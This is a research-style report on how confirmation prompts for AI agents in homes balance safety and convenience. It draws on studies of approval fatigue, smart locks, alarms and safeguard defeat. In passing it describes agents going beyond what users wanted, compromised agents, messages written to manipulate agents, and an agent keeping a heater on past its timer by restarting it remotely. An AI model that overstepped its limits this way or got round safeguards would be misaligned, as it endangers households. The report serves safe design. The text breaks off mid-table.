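Anthropic sells the automated review that did well in its experiment, and it published the result while making that product the default. The result for the human testers is still fairly solid. Anthropic recorded a yes or no from each of the 1,053 testers, so chance could shift the result by only about two percentage points either way.

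The result for automated review depends more on which commands were chosen, since a program should catch clearly dangerous ones. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, automated review missed 17%. Anthropic wrote then that it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of critical systems. Willison (2026), a software developer, responded to the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated review is better than constant prompting, but points out that the review let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that use hidden instructions.

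A larger doubt is that the testers had nothing of their own to protect, and they might well have refused more often on their own computers. A tester who thought "this is only a test machine" and clicked "approve" was right, since no harm followed. Developers also reason this way in ordinary work. Of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment.

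Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 requests from an office agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers refused 45% of the bad requests when shown a short description of the action, and 76% when shown the user's original instruction and a linked history of the agent's steps. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people without a software background blocked about 60% of the actions nobody had asked for when an agent sought approval for every everyday action.

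| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests among those shown | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest evidence | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 60% |

In the three higher rows, reviewing requests was the whole task, and bad requests were common enough that participants soon had reason to look for them. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done and met one bad request among many ordinary ones. Because that is closer to how people use agents, Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to everyday approval, while the others show what people can do when they are looking for bad requests. The studies also differ in their participants, wording and definitions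 of a bad request, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to how rare bad requests were.

### Would people guard their own front door better?

None of these experiments involved a lock or a heater, and there are good reasons to expect people to be more careful at home. "Unlock the front door" is easier to understand than a line of code, and Yan's participants, who saw everyday actions in plain language, did far better than Anthropic's testers. Residents also know things that a tester could not, such as whether a plumber is due. An agent that sends six prompts a night causes less fatigue than one that sends 50 in a working session. Finally, a resident who approved the wrong action would suffer any resulting burglary or fire.

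Higher stakes do not reliably make people careful. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven action types. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This association remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, but the survey cannot establish its cause. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with secretly compromised agents. Few participants noticed anything wrong, even in a medical task whose dangers participants rated as the most serious.

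People may not be much more careful when they own the thing at risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 31% of practitioners said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. This may be because employers or colleagues might notice a mistake at work, while usually nobody checks what an adult approves at home.

Plain wording can also hide the danger. A destructive command looks destructive to someone who can read it, but "Unlock the front door" reads the same whether a child has forgotten a key or a stranger's message has fooled the agent. Hossain and colleagues describe a similar case in an office, where a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with the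 raw invoices. A resident who sees only the last step would also have trouble recognizing a harmful request.

The share of harmful requests that people catch makes a large practical difference. Suppose the example household answers six prompts a night and one in 500 is harmful, so the agent makes a harmful request about every 83 days. If the adults catch 13.6% of these requests, they approve one about every 96 days, which is less than two weeks longer than if they caught none. If they catch 60%, they approve one about every 208 days.

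The catch rate probably differs between devices, even in the same home. A request to unlock the door at two in the morning would surprise most people, and developers say they look more closely at requests that surprise them. A request to turn on the space heater that arrives among the usual bedtime questions about lights and thermostats is probably easier to miss, like one bad command in a long coding session.

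## Which security settings households give up for convenience

Anthropic could count how many people had turned off Claude Code's prompts because its software recorded their settings, but researchers who study homes have mostly had to ask people. *Human-centric security for smart homes* (Cai, Pasquale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies of people and smart-home security. Most of the studies about users' experiences relied on one-off surveys or interviews, and only a few followed people in their own homes. The evidence on which settings households give up therefore comes largely from what owners say they do or would do.

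According to the review, people use few of the available protections. Many do not know the options exist, or find them hard to use or trust, and instead take measures such as using the device less. Some describe "security fatigue", a feeling that they have little control and that protection is futile. Unlike confirmation fatigue, it can affect people who have not seen many prompts.

### What smart-lock owners worry about

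*Exploring the Usability, Security, and Privacy of Smart Locks* (Hazazi and Shehab, 2023) reports interviews with 29 people in the United States, mostly students and staff at a university. All had used a smart lock for at least two months and shared access to it. Twenty said they had switched from an ordinary lock for convenience, and eight mentioned security.

When the researchers asked an open question about security and privacy worries, nine participants named hacking. Seven worried that someone might learn their access code by watching them type it or by looking at the worn or smudged keys on the keypad. Three feared physical tampering, two feared losing their phone, and two feared getting locked out. Few of these worries were strong. Thirteen participants were only slightly concerned about hacking, mostly because they did not think anyone would target their home.

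Most of the smart-lock users had added some protection. Twenty-four had a video doorbell, and four had a chain or swing guard. Auto-lock was among the features they used most. Twenty-one kept the lock's notifications on, most often to learn when the bolt had jammed. Eight kept them off because they disliked using the app or found the notifications annoying.

Two-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, was much less popular. Nobody suggested it until the researchers brought it up. Fourteen people then said their lock's app offered it, but only one used it frequently, with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. Some of the other 13 never used it, while others needed it only when they logged in from a new phone.

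Apart from the chain, these owners favored protections that take no effort at the door. But a doorbell camera records a burglar without stopping one, so it is a weak substitute for a check on who is opening the lock.

Smart locks make it convenient to share access, and 16 of the 29 participants gave it to people who lived elsewhere, such as babysitters, dog walkers and contractors, often for set hours only. Thirteen had never felt the need to withdraw anyone's access. Withdrawing access does not always work at once, because some locks need a phone's internet connection to fetch the current list of permitted users. If a dismissed dog walker's phone is offline, the lock may still open for them until it receives the new list. When Hazazi and Shehab showed participants a video of this flaw, most considered it very serious, but 19 said it would not make them go back to an ordinary lock. Some would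 look for a better smart lock instead.

Most participants thought a smart lock's convenience outweighed its weaknesses. They pointed out that burglars can pick ordinary locks, and they trusted the people they shared access with. Nineteen felt safer with a smart lock than with an ordinary one, partly because they could lock the door remotely. Many of these owners therefore did not think they were giving up security.

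People who feel they would be giving up security may never buy a smart lock. *Understanding and Improving the Usability, Security, and Privacy of Smart Locks* (Hazazi, 2024) cites a 2017 London study in which 64% of 54 respondents said they would hesitate to buy one. Interviews with owners exclude most such people.

### Doors that unlock themselves

Some owners set their locks to respond to a time or an event, which removes the need for a key, code or command. These automations are standing rules, in which the owner decides in advance on a whole class of later actions.

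Hazazi and Shehab (2024), in *Exploring End Users' Perceptions of Smart Lock Automation*, asked 21 smart-lock owners to write rules for an imaginary house with 11 kinds of devices and sensors. Ten of them already had automations involving the lock in their own homes. The 21 owners wrote 87 usable rules, and the researchers classed 25 of these as convenience rules. One unlocked the front door on weekdays after 7am. Another silenced the alarm whenever someone opened the door with an access code.

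The owners then rated how much each rule would improve different aspects of home life, from 1 (strongly disagree that it would help) to 5 (strongly agree). Convenience rules averaged 4.80 for convenience but only 2.60 for the sense of security while away, slightly below the neutral score of 3. On average, then, owners recognized that these rules had a security drawback.

When asked an open question, the owners raised no security or privacy concern about 78 of the 87 rules. But they raised reliability concerns about 32 rules, and some of these were also about security. One participant feared that the doorbell might mistake a stranger for a trusted person, open the door and turn off the alarm. The figure of 78 therefore understates how worried the owners were.

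Automatic locking involves less of a trade-off. The researchers put 19 rules in a "proactive security" category, which included locking the door and arming the alarm at 10pm. These rules averaged 4.42 for overall security and 4.32 for convenience. However, they can lock out a resident who is out walking the dog, which is a good reason to turn auto-lock off. In the 2023 interviews, eight of the 29 owners had been locked out at least once because of the smart lock, usually after a dead battery or a lost connection.

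To write an accurate prompt, a designer also has to know which standing rules the action will trigger. One owner in the 2023 interviews had a rule that disabled the burglar alarm whenever an authorized user unlocked the door. If an agent used that owner's account, the system might treat the agent as an authorized user. In that case, a resident who approved "Unlock the front door" would also turn off the alarm without being told.

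### Why people dislike saying a PIN aloud

A voice PIN is a simple safeguard, but users have to say it aloud in a room where others may be listening. Ponticello, Fassl and Krombholz (2021) interviewed 16 people in Germany, Austria and Italy, mainly Alexa users, for *Exploring Authentication for Security-Sensitive Tasks on Smart Home Voice Assistants*. The interviews covered four imagined situations: sending money during a dinner party, paying a bill in front of the television, checking bank transactions while gardening, and unlocking the front door with arms full of groceries.

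The participants worried most about people overhearing the PIN. Nearly all generally trusted their friends, but not always with money or private information. Some shared their PIN with a partner, while others feared what a partner might do with it after a bad breakup. One said that children "soak everything up like a sponge" and might use the PIN to make transfers. Participants expected pranks from friends and children more than theft.

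One participant was sure that people would choose the same PIN for their front door and debit card. Someone who overheard it might then be able to use it at a cash machine, which gives people another reason not to say it in front of others. Some also found it awkward to talk to the assistant around other people, or to draw attention to money.

Most participants said that if they considered the protection inadequate, they would not use the feature, especially if they could do the same task on a phone or computer. A low rate of PIN removal in usage data may therefore be due to few people having turned on voice unlocking in the first place.

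Some participants still preferred a PIN to nothing, since it would stop a visiting friend from paying a bill as a joke. They also thought it would prevent accidents, because nobody says their code in ordinary conversation. An assistant that mishears a remark as "unlock the door" would still need the four-digit PIN before unlocking it.

Confirming on a phone avoids the eavesdropping, but one participant described a second device as "defeating the point of the Alexa". *Authentication methods for voice services on smart speakers* (Renz, Neff and colleagues, 2023) compared this option with others in an online survey of 696 people and a laboratory test with 18. Survey participants saw cartoons of five methods, including a card reader. Laboratory participants tried a mock voice-banking service, which replaced the card reader with a method based on a sound from the phone. Both groups ranked the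 methods, and the table gives the average scores, where 5 is best.

| Method | Security, survey | Ease, survey | Security, lab | Ease, lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken PIN | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Voice recognition | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Button in a phone app | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Reading out a code from a phone app | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Bank card reader | 3.4 | 1.9 | not tested | not tested |
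| Sound played by the phone | not tested | not tested | 2.2 | 3.7 |

People mostly ranked the methods that took more effort as more secure. In the survey, the spoken PIN came first for ease and fourth for security. In the laboratory, it fell behind the two methods that took less effort, although with only 18 people the difference could be due to chance. Several laboratory participants complained about having to switch their attention to the phone, and one said they might as well use the phone for the whole task.

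A household that uses an agent may mind phone confirmation less. The main complaint is that it interrupts hands-free commands, but if the agent acts while everyone is out, nobody is giving a command to interrupt.

These studies explain why someone might disable a voice PIN, but none reports what share of users do so.

### When the system refuses the right person

A safeguard can also annoy people by failing to recognize them. Most of the people Ponticello and colleagues interviewed had seen voice recognition make mistakes. One pointed out that a person's voice changes with a cold and between morning and evening.

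*Clap On, Clap Off* (He, Hainline and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 46 people online about five ways for a home to identify its users, including fingerprints, cameras and voice. Most said they would give up after at most three failed attempts. The researchers concluded that people would accept the system turning away a legitimate user only if this happened less than once a month.

A family of three might use a lock 180 times a month, or twice a day each. To stay below one false refusal a month, the system must wrongly refuse fewer than one attempt in 180, or about 0.55%. A system that is right 98% of the time would wrongly refuse this family three or four times a month.

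The researchers warn that frequent refusals could lead people to turn authentication off entirely. This is a prediction, since they asked people what they would tolerate and did not observe anyone using a lock. The same could plausibly happen with voice PINs, because Alexa disables voice unlocking after three failed attempts. An owner whose speaker fails to recognize the PIN three times may not bother to set up voice unlocking again, and the household then loses the feature without anyone deciding to give it up.

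Residents can dismiss an unnecessary prompt with one tap, but a lock that wrongly refuses them can leave them stuck outside. If designers make identification stricter to keep out intruders, the lock will usually refuse more residents as well.

### One person's settings in a shared home

People in a household may disagree about a safeguard that has only one setting. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) surveyed 425 people online about who should have access to home devices. Each participant considered one of 22 functions, such as turning lights on or deleting a lock's activity log, and said whether a spouse, a teenager, a younger child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbor should be able to use it always, sometimes or never.

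On average across the functions, 93.5% of respondents would always allow a spouse to use a function. Only 18.1% would always allow a visiting relative, 10.3% a babysitter, 8.3% a child of eight and 0.7% a neighbor. Answers also varied widely between functions of the same device. On average, 76.8% said they would never let the other person delete the lock's log, compared with 25.6% for answering the door. About 19 people considered each function, so the figures for single functions are rough.

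Many of their answers depended on circumstances. Two-thirds of those asked about answering the door would let a babysitter do it sometimes, for example when the parents were out. The products that the researchers examined seldom supported such rules. The Nest thermostat gave another person either full control or none, and the August lock distinguished only owners from guests. A parent who wants the babysitter to have one function must grant several or refuse them all. Parents who grant too much access may therefore be choosing the closest available setting rather than being careless.

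A single set of permissions can also cause conflict. Trusting a spouse, as the participants did, suits most couples, but it is dangerous for someone whose partner is abusive or has moved out. One lock owner interviewed in 2023 said the flaw that lets people keep opening the door after their access is withdrawn was especially serious for victims of stalking and domestic violence.

Less serious conflicts arise when one resident creates a rule and the others do not know about it. In the automation study, participants raised concerns about human error for 12 of the 87 rules. These included residents setting off a rule they had never heard of, and children typing the wrong code and triggering an alarm. Some said they would avoid certain automations in a home with children.

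The studies provide little evidence about residents who don't choose their own security settings. The automation study was limited to people with administrator rights over their devices. Cai and colleagues note that whoever installs a device may understand it and its use of data better than the rest of the household. If that person removes a PIN, the others may not know.

An agent could undo the distinctions between users that a household has managed to set up. If it is connected through a parent's account but takes requests from anyone in the room, a babysitter could ask it for things the babysitter's own account does not allow. The agent therefore needs to identify who is asking, as well as whose account it is using.

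### Settings that nobody chose

Some weak settings have causes other than a preference for convenience. Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, watched 28 people in the Netherlands try to follow two pieces of official advice: change the default password and check for updates. The study used six bestselling devices, including a camera, a smart plug and an Amazon speaker. Each person tried to follow both pieces of advice on three of the devices, for a total of 84 sessions per piece of advice.

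The researchers had found no default password of the kind the advice described on any of the six devices. In 50 of the password sessions, participants instead reached the password for an online account, which controls access to the maker's service. In 49 of those, they concluded that they had followed the advice. If a survey had asked these people whether they had changed the device's default password, they would probably have said yes.

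Updates were not much easier. All six devices let users update the software, but participants established whether the device was up to date in fewer than half of the update sessions. They tended to blame themselves instead of the device or the advice. The participants had about ten minutes per task and had not chosen these devices, so owners with more time might do better. Even so, the study shows that researchers cannot infer from an unsafe setting that someone decided to accept the risk.

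Manufacturers trade security for convenience as well. *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems* (2025) tested consumer devices under realistic home conditions. All the devices encrypted their communications, and the weaknesses came from design decisions that favored uninterrupted operation and minimal user interaction. The study recommends that devices check a user's authority repeatedly instead of relying on the initial pairing. Repeated checks would improve security, but each one that requires a person to respond adds another prompt.

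### Where people want more protection

People do sometimes want stronger safeguards. Six of the 29 lock owners wanted better authentication, such as a fingerprint or face scan instead of a code. Participants in Ponticello and colleagues' interviews wanted stronger checks when they were away from home, and for moving money rather than viewing a balance. Most participants in the survey of 425 people preferred strict limits for everyone except spouses and teenagers.

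The participants gave those answers without having to live with the restrictions they recommended, and they may not accept them in practice. In the automation study, participants were willing to set up 86.2% of their rules even if this took extra steps, such as registering faces for recognition. They would refuse to pay a monthly fee for about two-thirds of the rules, including all 22 that they had designed mainly for convenience. People seem to accept a one-time effort more easily than a recurring burden, and a PIN takes time and attention at every use.

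Ponticello and colleagues propose a "guard mode" that a resident turns on when leaving the house or going to bed, after which the assistant requires stronger authentication. On returning, the resident proves their identity once, perhaps with two methods, and the easier everyday checks resume. The example household would have strict checks on the lock and the heater overnight without needing a PIN for every command during the day. The researchers did not build or test guard mode, so nobody knows whether households would remember to turn it on.

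## Why people defeat timers, alarms and guards

Researchers can observe physical safeguards more directly than a household's security settings. They can test a smoke alarm, or look through a car window to see whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Most of these safeguards are older than connected homes and have no confirmation prompts, but they show how people respond to protection that gets in their way.

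### Ovens and heaters that turn themselves off

Many ovens sold in the United States turn themselves off after 12 hours of continuous use. The timer protects against a forgotten oven, though it does little about a pan that catches fire in the first hour. Most cooking takes far less than 12 hours, so few owners reach the limit. On some models, owners who need longer can disable the timer in the settings.

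Sabbath mode is another way to suspend the limit. Observant Jews do not light or adjust an oven on the Sabbath, which lasts about 25 hours, but many leave one on to keep food warm. A 12-hour limit would turn the oven off early on Saturday morning, and nobody in the household could turn it back on. Sabbath mode therefore typically keeps the oven running until someone turns the mode off, so the oven can stay on indefinitely if the household forgets.

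Portable space heaters often have a timer too, usually of a few hours, and a switch that cuts the power if the heater tips over. The timer interrupts people much more often than an oven's does, because many people run a heater all evening. If the heater is connected, the owner may be able to lengthen or remove the timer with a few taps in an app. Manufacturers could count how many owners do this, but public figures are hard to find, whereas smoke alarms have been studied much more.

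### Smoke alarms without batteries

Most home smoke alarms use one of two types of sensor. Ionization alarms react quickly to flaming fires, but also to cooking. Photoelectric alarms, which detect light scattered by smoke, react sooner to smoldering fires and are less sensitive to cooking. An alarm that sounds when there is no uncontrolled fire is called a nuisance alarm, the counterpart of a nuisance prompt.

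*Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (Mueller et al., 2008) describes a trial in King County, Washington, in which 761 low- and middle-income households received either ionization or photoelectric alarms. Nine months later, 20% of the ionization alarms no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones, and the difference persisted at 15 months. For both types, the most common reason was a disconnected or missing battery. Households were assigned an alarm type at random, so differences between the households are unlikely to explain the fourfold gap.

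Nuisance alarms probably explain why people disable ionization alarms more often than photoelectric ones. *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* reports that homes with ionization alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms of homes with photoelectric alarms. After six months, 11 of the ionization alarms (19%) were out of use because someone had disconnected them, compared with two of the photoelectric alarms (4%). The numbers are small but agree with the larger trial. Some people take out a battery to use it elsewhere or to stop the low-battery chirp, but that should happen about as often with either type.

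An ionization alarm may still give an earlier warning of a flaming fire. But if 80% of ionization alarms and 95% of photoelectric alarms are working, the working ionization alarms have to give a timely warning about 19% more often to protect as many homes. A designer who compares safeguards only while they are switched on will not account for the ones that aren't working.

Installers can also help keep alarms working. In a randomized trial, *Increasing smoke alarm operability through theory-based health education*, some households got hands-on practice when their alarms were installed. Two years later, these homes had one additional working alarm for every three households.

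### Guards on factory machines

Many industrial machines have an interlocked guard, a door or cover with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. Workers can defeat the guard by fitting a spare part to the switch, so that the machine runs even when the guard is open.

German accident insurers commissioned research into how common it was for workers to defeat machine guards. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports on 940 questionnaires from safety experts, mainly about metalworking companies. Going by their impressions, the experts estimated that, on average, workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%, or 37% in all. The researchers also examined 202 actual cases. On some of those machines, workers could not do certain jobs without defeating the guard. Operators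 also rated the resulting danger much lower than inspectors did.

According to DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella organization, most of the machines with defeated guards were recent and carried the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European rules. In some cases, the supplier had explained how to defeat the guard and provided the tools.

A later survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, produced a lower estimate. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that between 2020 and 2022, respondents put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 27.2%, including 10% where they were permanently defeated. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the later survey covered more industries. In wood and metal companies, the estimate was 39.6%, slightly above the 2006 figure, although that figure was for protective devices rather than machines.

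In the later survey, about 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers hindering work less. Respondents most often said that workers defeat safeguards when clearing faults (63%), setting up the machine (52%) and repairing it (51%). These are all legitimate jobs that often require workers to see moving parts up close. Small-scale research for HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also linked defeated interlocks to setting up machines and removing metal shavings.

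Managers' attitudes also seem to matter. Where managers at least sometimes tolerated the defeat of guards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The estimates for permanent defeat were 10.9% and 5.7%. A permanently defeated guard also endangers people who don't know about it, much as one adult's "always allow" can endanger the rest of a household.

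### How to rate the incentive to defeat a guard

The 2006 research led to a procedure for finding the safeguards that people are likely to defeat. DGUV's *A new app* (2018) notes that ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocked guards, also uses this procedure. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), tells designers to minimize the motivation to defeat a guard. It defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock. Its examples of such objects include coins, string and adhesive tape.

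The equipment maker Pilz, in *Stop manipulation* (2020), reproduces the rating table and the sequence of decisions. Together with DGUV's instructions, they amount to five steps:

1. List the machine's operating modes, such as automatic running, setup and service, and every task people perform, including clearing faults and checking samples.
2. For each task, establish whether the rules permit it in that mode and whether someone can do it without defeating the guard. If not, DGUV considers the machine unsafe, whatever the remaining ratings.
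3. Rate what a person would gain by defeating the guard as nothing, minor or substantial. The table names eleven possible benefits, including convenience, speed, a better view, less walking and fewer interruptions.
4. Treat even one minor benefit as an incentive, and try to remove it by changing the design or adding an operating mode. A setup mode, for example, might let the machine move only while the worker holds down a switch.
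5. If some incentive remains, make defeat harder, for instance by welding the switch in place, hiding it, or using a coded part that a spare magnet cannot imitate.

Raters should know how the machine works in practice. Their ratings are still judgments, and a rating of "substantial" does not predict what share of users will act on the incentive.

### Applying the method to the space heater

Suppose the space heater in the example household turns itself off after two hours and restarts only when someone presses a button on it. Suppose also that the manufacturer tells people not to run it while they are asleep or out. The household uses the heater for four tasks. The ratings below are illustrative.

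| Task | Permitted? | Possible without defeating the timer? | Gain from defeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming the bedroom for an hour before bed | Yes | Yes | None |
| Heating a home office for an eight-hour workday | Yes | Yes, with three restarts | Minor for convenience, substantial for fewer interruptions |
| Keeping the bedroom warm all night | No | No, unless someone gets up to restart it | Substantial for both |
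| Protecting pipes from frost while everyone is away | No | No | Substantial, since nobody is there to restart it |

The home office case is the easiest to fix. The designer could let the heater keep running while a sensor detects someone awake in the room, or sound a chime ten minutes before the shutoff so that the user can extend it from the desk. Either change still protects against a forgotten heater and removes most of the reason to disable the timer.

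The last two rows are harder to address. A maker can forbid overnight heating in the manual, but a family with a cold bedroom still has a reason to run the heater overnight. A longer timer would end the annoyance only by removing the protection, so if the heater cannot run overnight safely, the household needs a different source of heat.

An agent changes the rating because it can defeat the timer without changing the timer's settings. If the heater also accepts start commands over the network, an adult can tell the agent to keep the bedroom warm, and the agent can restart the heater every two hours until morning. Each command looks ordinary, but the two-hour limit protected the household partly because someone had to be awake and standing next to the heater to restart it. To keep that protection, the designer could block remote restarts after a timed shutoff, which is like putting a guard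 switch out of reach.

### The seat belt interlock

American drivers defeated a safeguard on a much larger scale in 1974. From 1972, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had required new cars without automatic protection such as airbags to have a warning light and buzzer for unfastened belts. Drivers silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind them. From August 1973, NHTSA required a starter interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had sat down and then pulled out or fastened their belts.

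The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one earlier study funded by the regulator, NHTSA, and it used rental cars. Belt use was 56% with a seat belt interlock and about 50% with reminders alone, a difference that was not significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

Belt use in private cars rose sharply at first. For *Safety Belt Interlock System* (1975), Westefeld and Phillips had observers look into cars at intersections in 19 cities. In February 1974, 64% of drivers and front passengers in 1974 models wore both lap and shoulder belts. By October, 41% did. In 1973 models, which had only the light and buzzer, the figure stayed between 3% and 6%.

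The interlock probably does not explain all of this gap. The 1974 cars also had a lap and shoulder belt joined in one piece, so anyone who fastened the lap belt had the shoulder belt at hand. Including people who wore only a lap belt, the October figures were 51% and 28%. The difference was still large, even though many drivers had defeated the system by then.

In telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars, 33% said someone had defeated their interlock, about the share the rental-car study had predicted. Most had unplugged the seat sensor. Another 13% tricked the system, for instance by buckling the belt behind their back. A further 23% wanted to defeat it but had not. They most often said they had never got around to it, and few mentioned the law.

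Drivers who had defeated or tricked the interlock most often cited inconvenience, discomfort and short trips. Some wanted to start the engine only to warm it up or move the car in the driveway. Nine percent of all drivers said their car sometimes would not start even with the belt fastened. Other drivers objected to the belt itself, felt trapped by it or opposed the system on principle, and a more reliable sensor would not have satisfied them.

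Congress ended the requirement after many complaints. *Public Law 93-492*, enacted on October 27, 1974, barred safety standards from requiring the interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The law prohibited dealers and repair shops from disabling other required safety devices, but made an exception for these two. NHTSA dropped the interlock requirement two days later. A light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds replaced it. In a later rental-car study described by the Transportation Research Board, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

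Carmakers have since tried a milder version. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a General Motors system, offered on some 2015 fleet cars, that stops an unbelted driver from shifting into gear for 30 seconds. The driver can warm up the engine during the wait and then drive away, and so has less reason to cut a wire to disable the system.

### When an override pays off

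People tend to defeat a safeguard when it often obstructs something legitimate and is easy to defeat. A rough way to express this is that an override pays off for the user when

*n* × *c* × *T* > *D* + *h*

*n* is the number of interruptions a day, *c* is the time each one takes, *T* is the number of days the user expects to keep the device, and *D* is the one-time effort of defeating the safeguard. The last term, *h*, is the harm the user expects from losing the protection, measured as the time they would give up to avoid it.

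A driver in 1974 who started the car four times a day and lost five seconds to the seat-belt interlock each time would lose 20 seconds a day, or about two hours a year. If unplugging the sensor took five minutes, the driver would recover that time in 15 days. The driver would then keep the interlock only if they valued its protection more than the time they would save after that. Someone who believed that belts were unnecessary on short trips would unplug it.

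The interviews fit this account loosely. Among drivers who had owned their car for up to six months, 30% reported a defeated interlock, compared with 40% of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months. The share also rose with annual mileage, from 28% below 10,000 miles to 43% at 20,000 or more. But mileage is a poor measure of how often someone starts a car, and malfunctions also became more common as cars aged.

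By the same reasoning, a 12-hour oven limit that interrupts someone once a year is barely worth opening the settings menu to change. The two-hour heater timer interrupts the person in the home office three times a day, so a one-minute change in an app almost immediately saves more effort than it takes. For an agent's prompt with an "always allow" button beside "allow", *D* is practically zero, because removing the safeguard takes no more effort than answering the prompt once.

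Making a safeguard harder to defeat raises *D* but doesn't reduce the annoyance. NHTSA did this when it required drivers to sit down before fastening the belt, which stopped them from knotting belts. Many drivers put up with the new system, but within about a year a third of drivers had an interlock that they or someone else had disabled, usually by pulling out a plug.

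## Deciding which agent actions should prompt

Nuisance prompts make people less attentive and tempt them to switch safeguards off, so a designer can treat a household's attention as limited and prompt only for the few actions where a refusal would prevent the most harm.

### Attention as a shared budget

All the devices in a home draw on the same people's attention, but no manufacturer is charged for the attention its devices use. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) describes each false alarm or unnecessary prompt as a negative externality, meaning a harm that falls on others. An "Are you sure?" prompt from a lamp does little harm to the lamp's maker, but it may make people less attentive to prompts from the heater. The paper discusses a tax on the use of attention, similar to a tax on pollution.

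In medical software, adding prompts can make users less likely to accept each one. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to almost 1.3 million on-screen reminders about vaccines, screening tests and similar care. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit. It also dropped by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The study compared clinicians with each other, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for how ill their patients were. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. In this setting, the number of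 prompts per visit seems to have mattered more than long exposure to any one of them.

The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) cites guidance that recommends an average of 144 alarms a day for industrial plants, or one every ten minutes. The actual averages it lists range from 900 to 2,000 a day, depending on the industry. At one petrochemical plant, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity. If prompts in a home are as unevenly distributed, fixing one or two devices would eliminate most prompts and leave room for others.

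Researchers have begun to test question budgets for AI agents as well. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited eight AI models to between one and three questions per customer-service or shopping task. They measured the burden on users' attention by counting one unit per question, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for example because the user had already answered it. The limits reduced this burden by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions.

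An AI model played the users in these tests, so they could not measure fatigue. The limit on questions excluded confirmations that a company's rules required. Once an agent reached the limit, it carried on without asking. That is tolerable when choosing the size of a milk carton, but an agent that can no longer ask should not turn on a heater.

### What should decide an action's tier

To choose a tier, a designer needs to know how bad the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how likely the command is to be wrong, whether the user asked for it, and whether someone is available to answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes similar criteria for automating software work, calls reversibility the most important because it lets people recover from an error.

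Reversing a device's state does not always reverse the consequences. An adult can relock a door in seconds but cannot undo a theft committed while it was open. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: there is a complete record of the earlier state, the person can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A briefly unlocked door can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third. Restoring the earlier state can also do damage. In tests with files, putting back a saved copy erased work that someone had done since. Similarly, returning a thermostat to its setting before the agent's command could erase a change that another resident made later.

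The chance of error depends on where the command came from. If an adult says "Turn on the bedroom heater", the agent may have misheard, but a confirmation will usually be a nuisance. If the agent starts the heater because it read a message about a cold room, its inference could easily be wrong. And if the message came from outside the household, someone may have written it to manipulate the agent.

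A prompt also works only if someone can answer it in time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there isn't enough time for that review, asking about each action is not workable. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* applies the same principle to plant alarms, where operators need time to respond before the situation escalates.

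These criteria can put one device in several tiers, as in this illustrative scheme for the example household:

| Action | Possible harm | Where the command came from | Who is available | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
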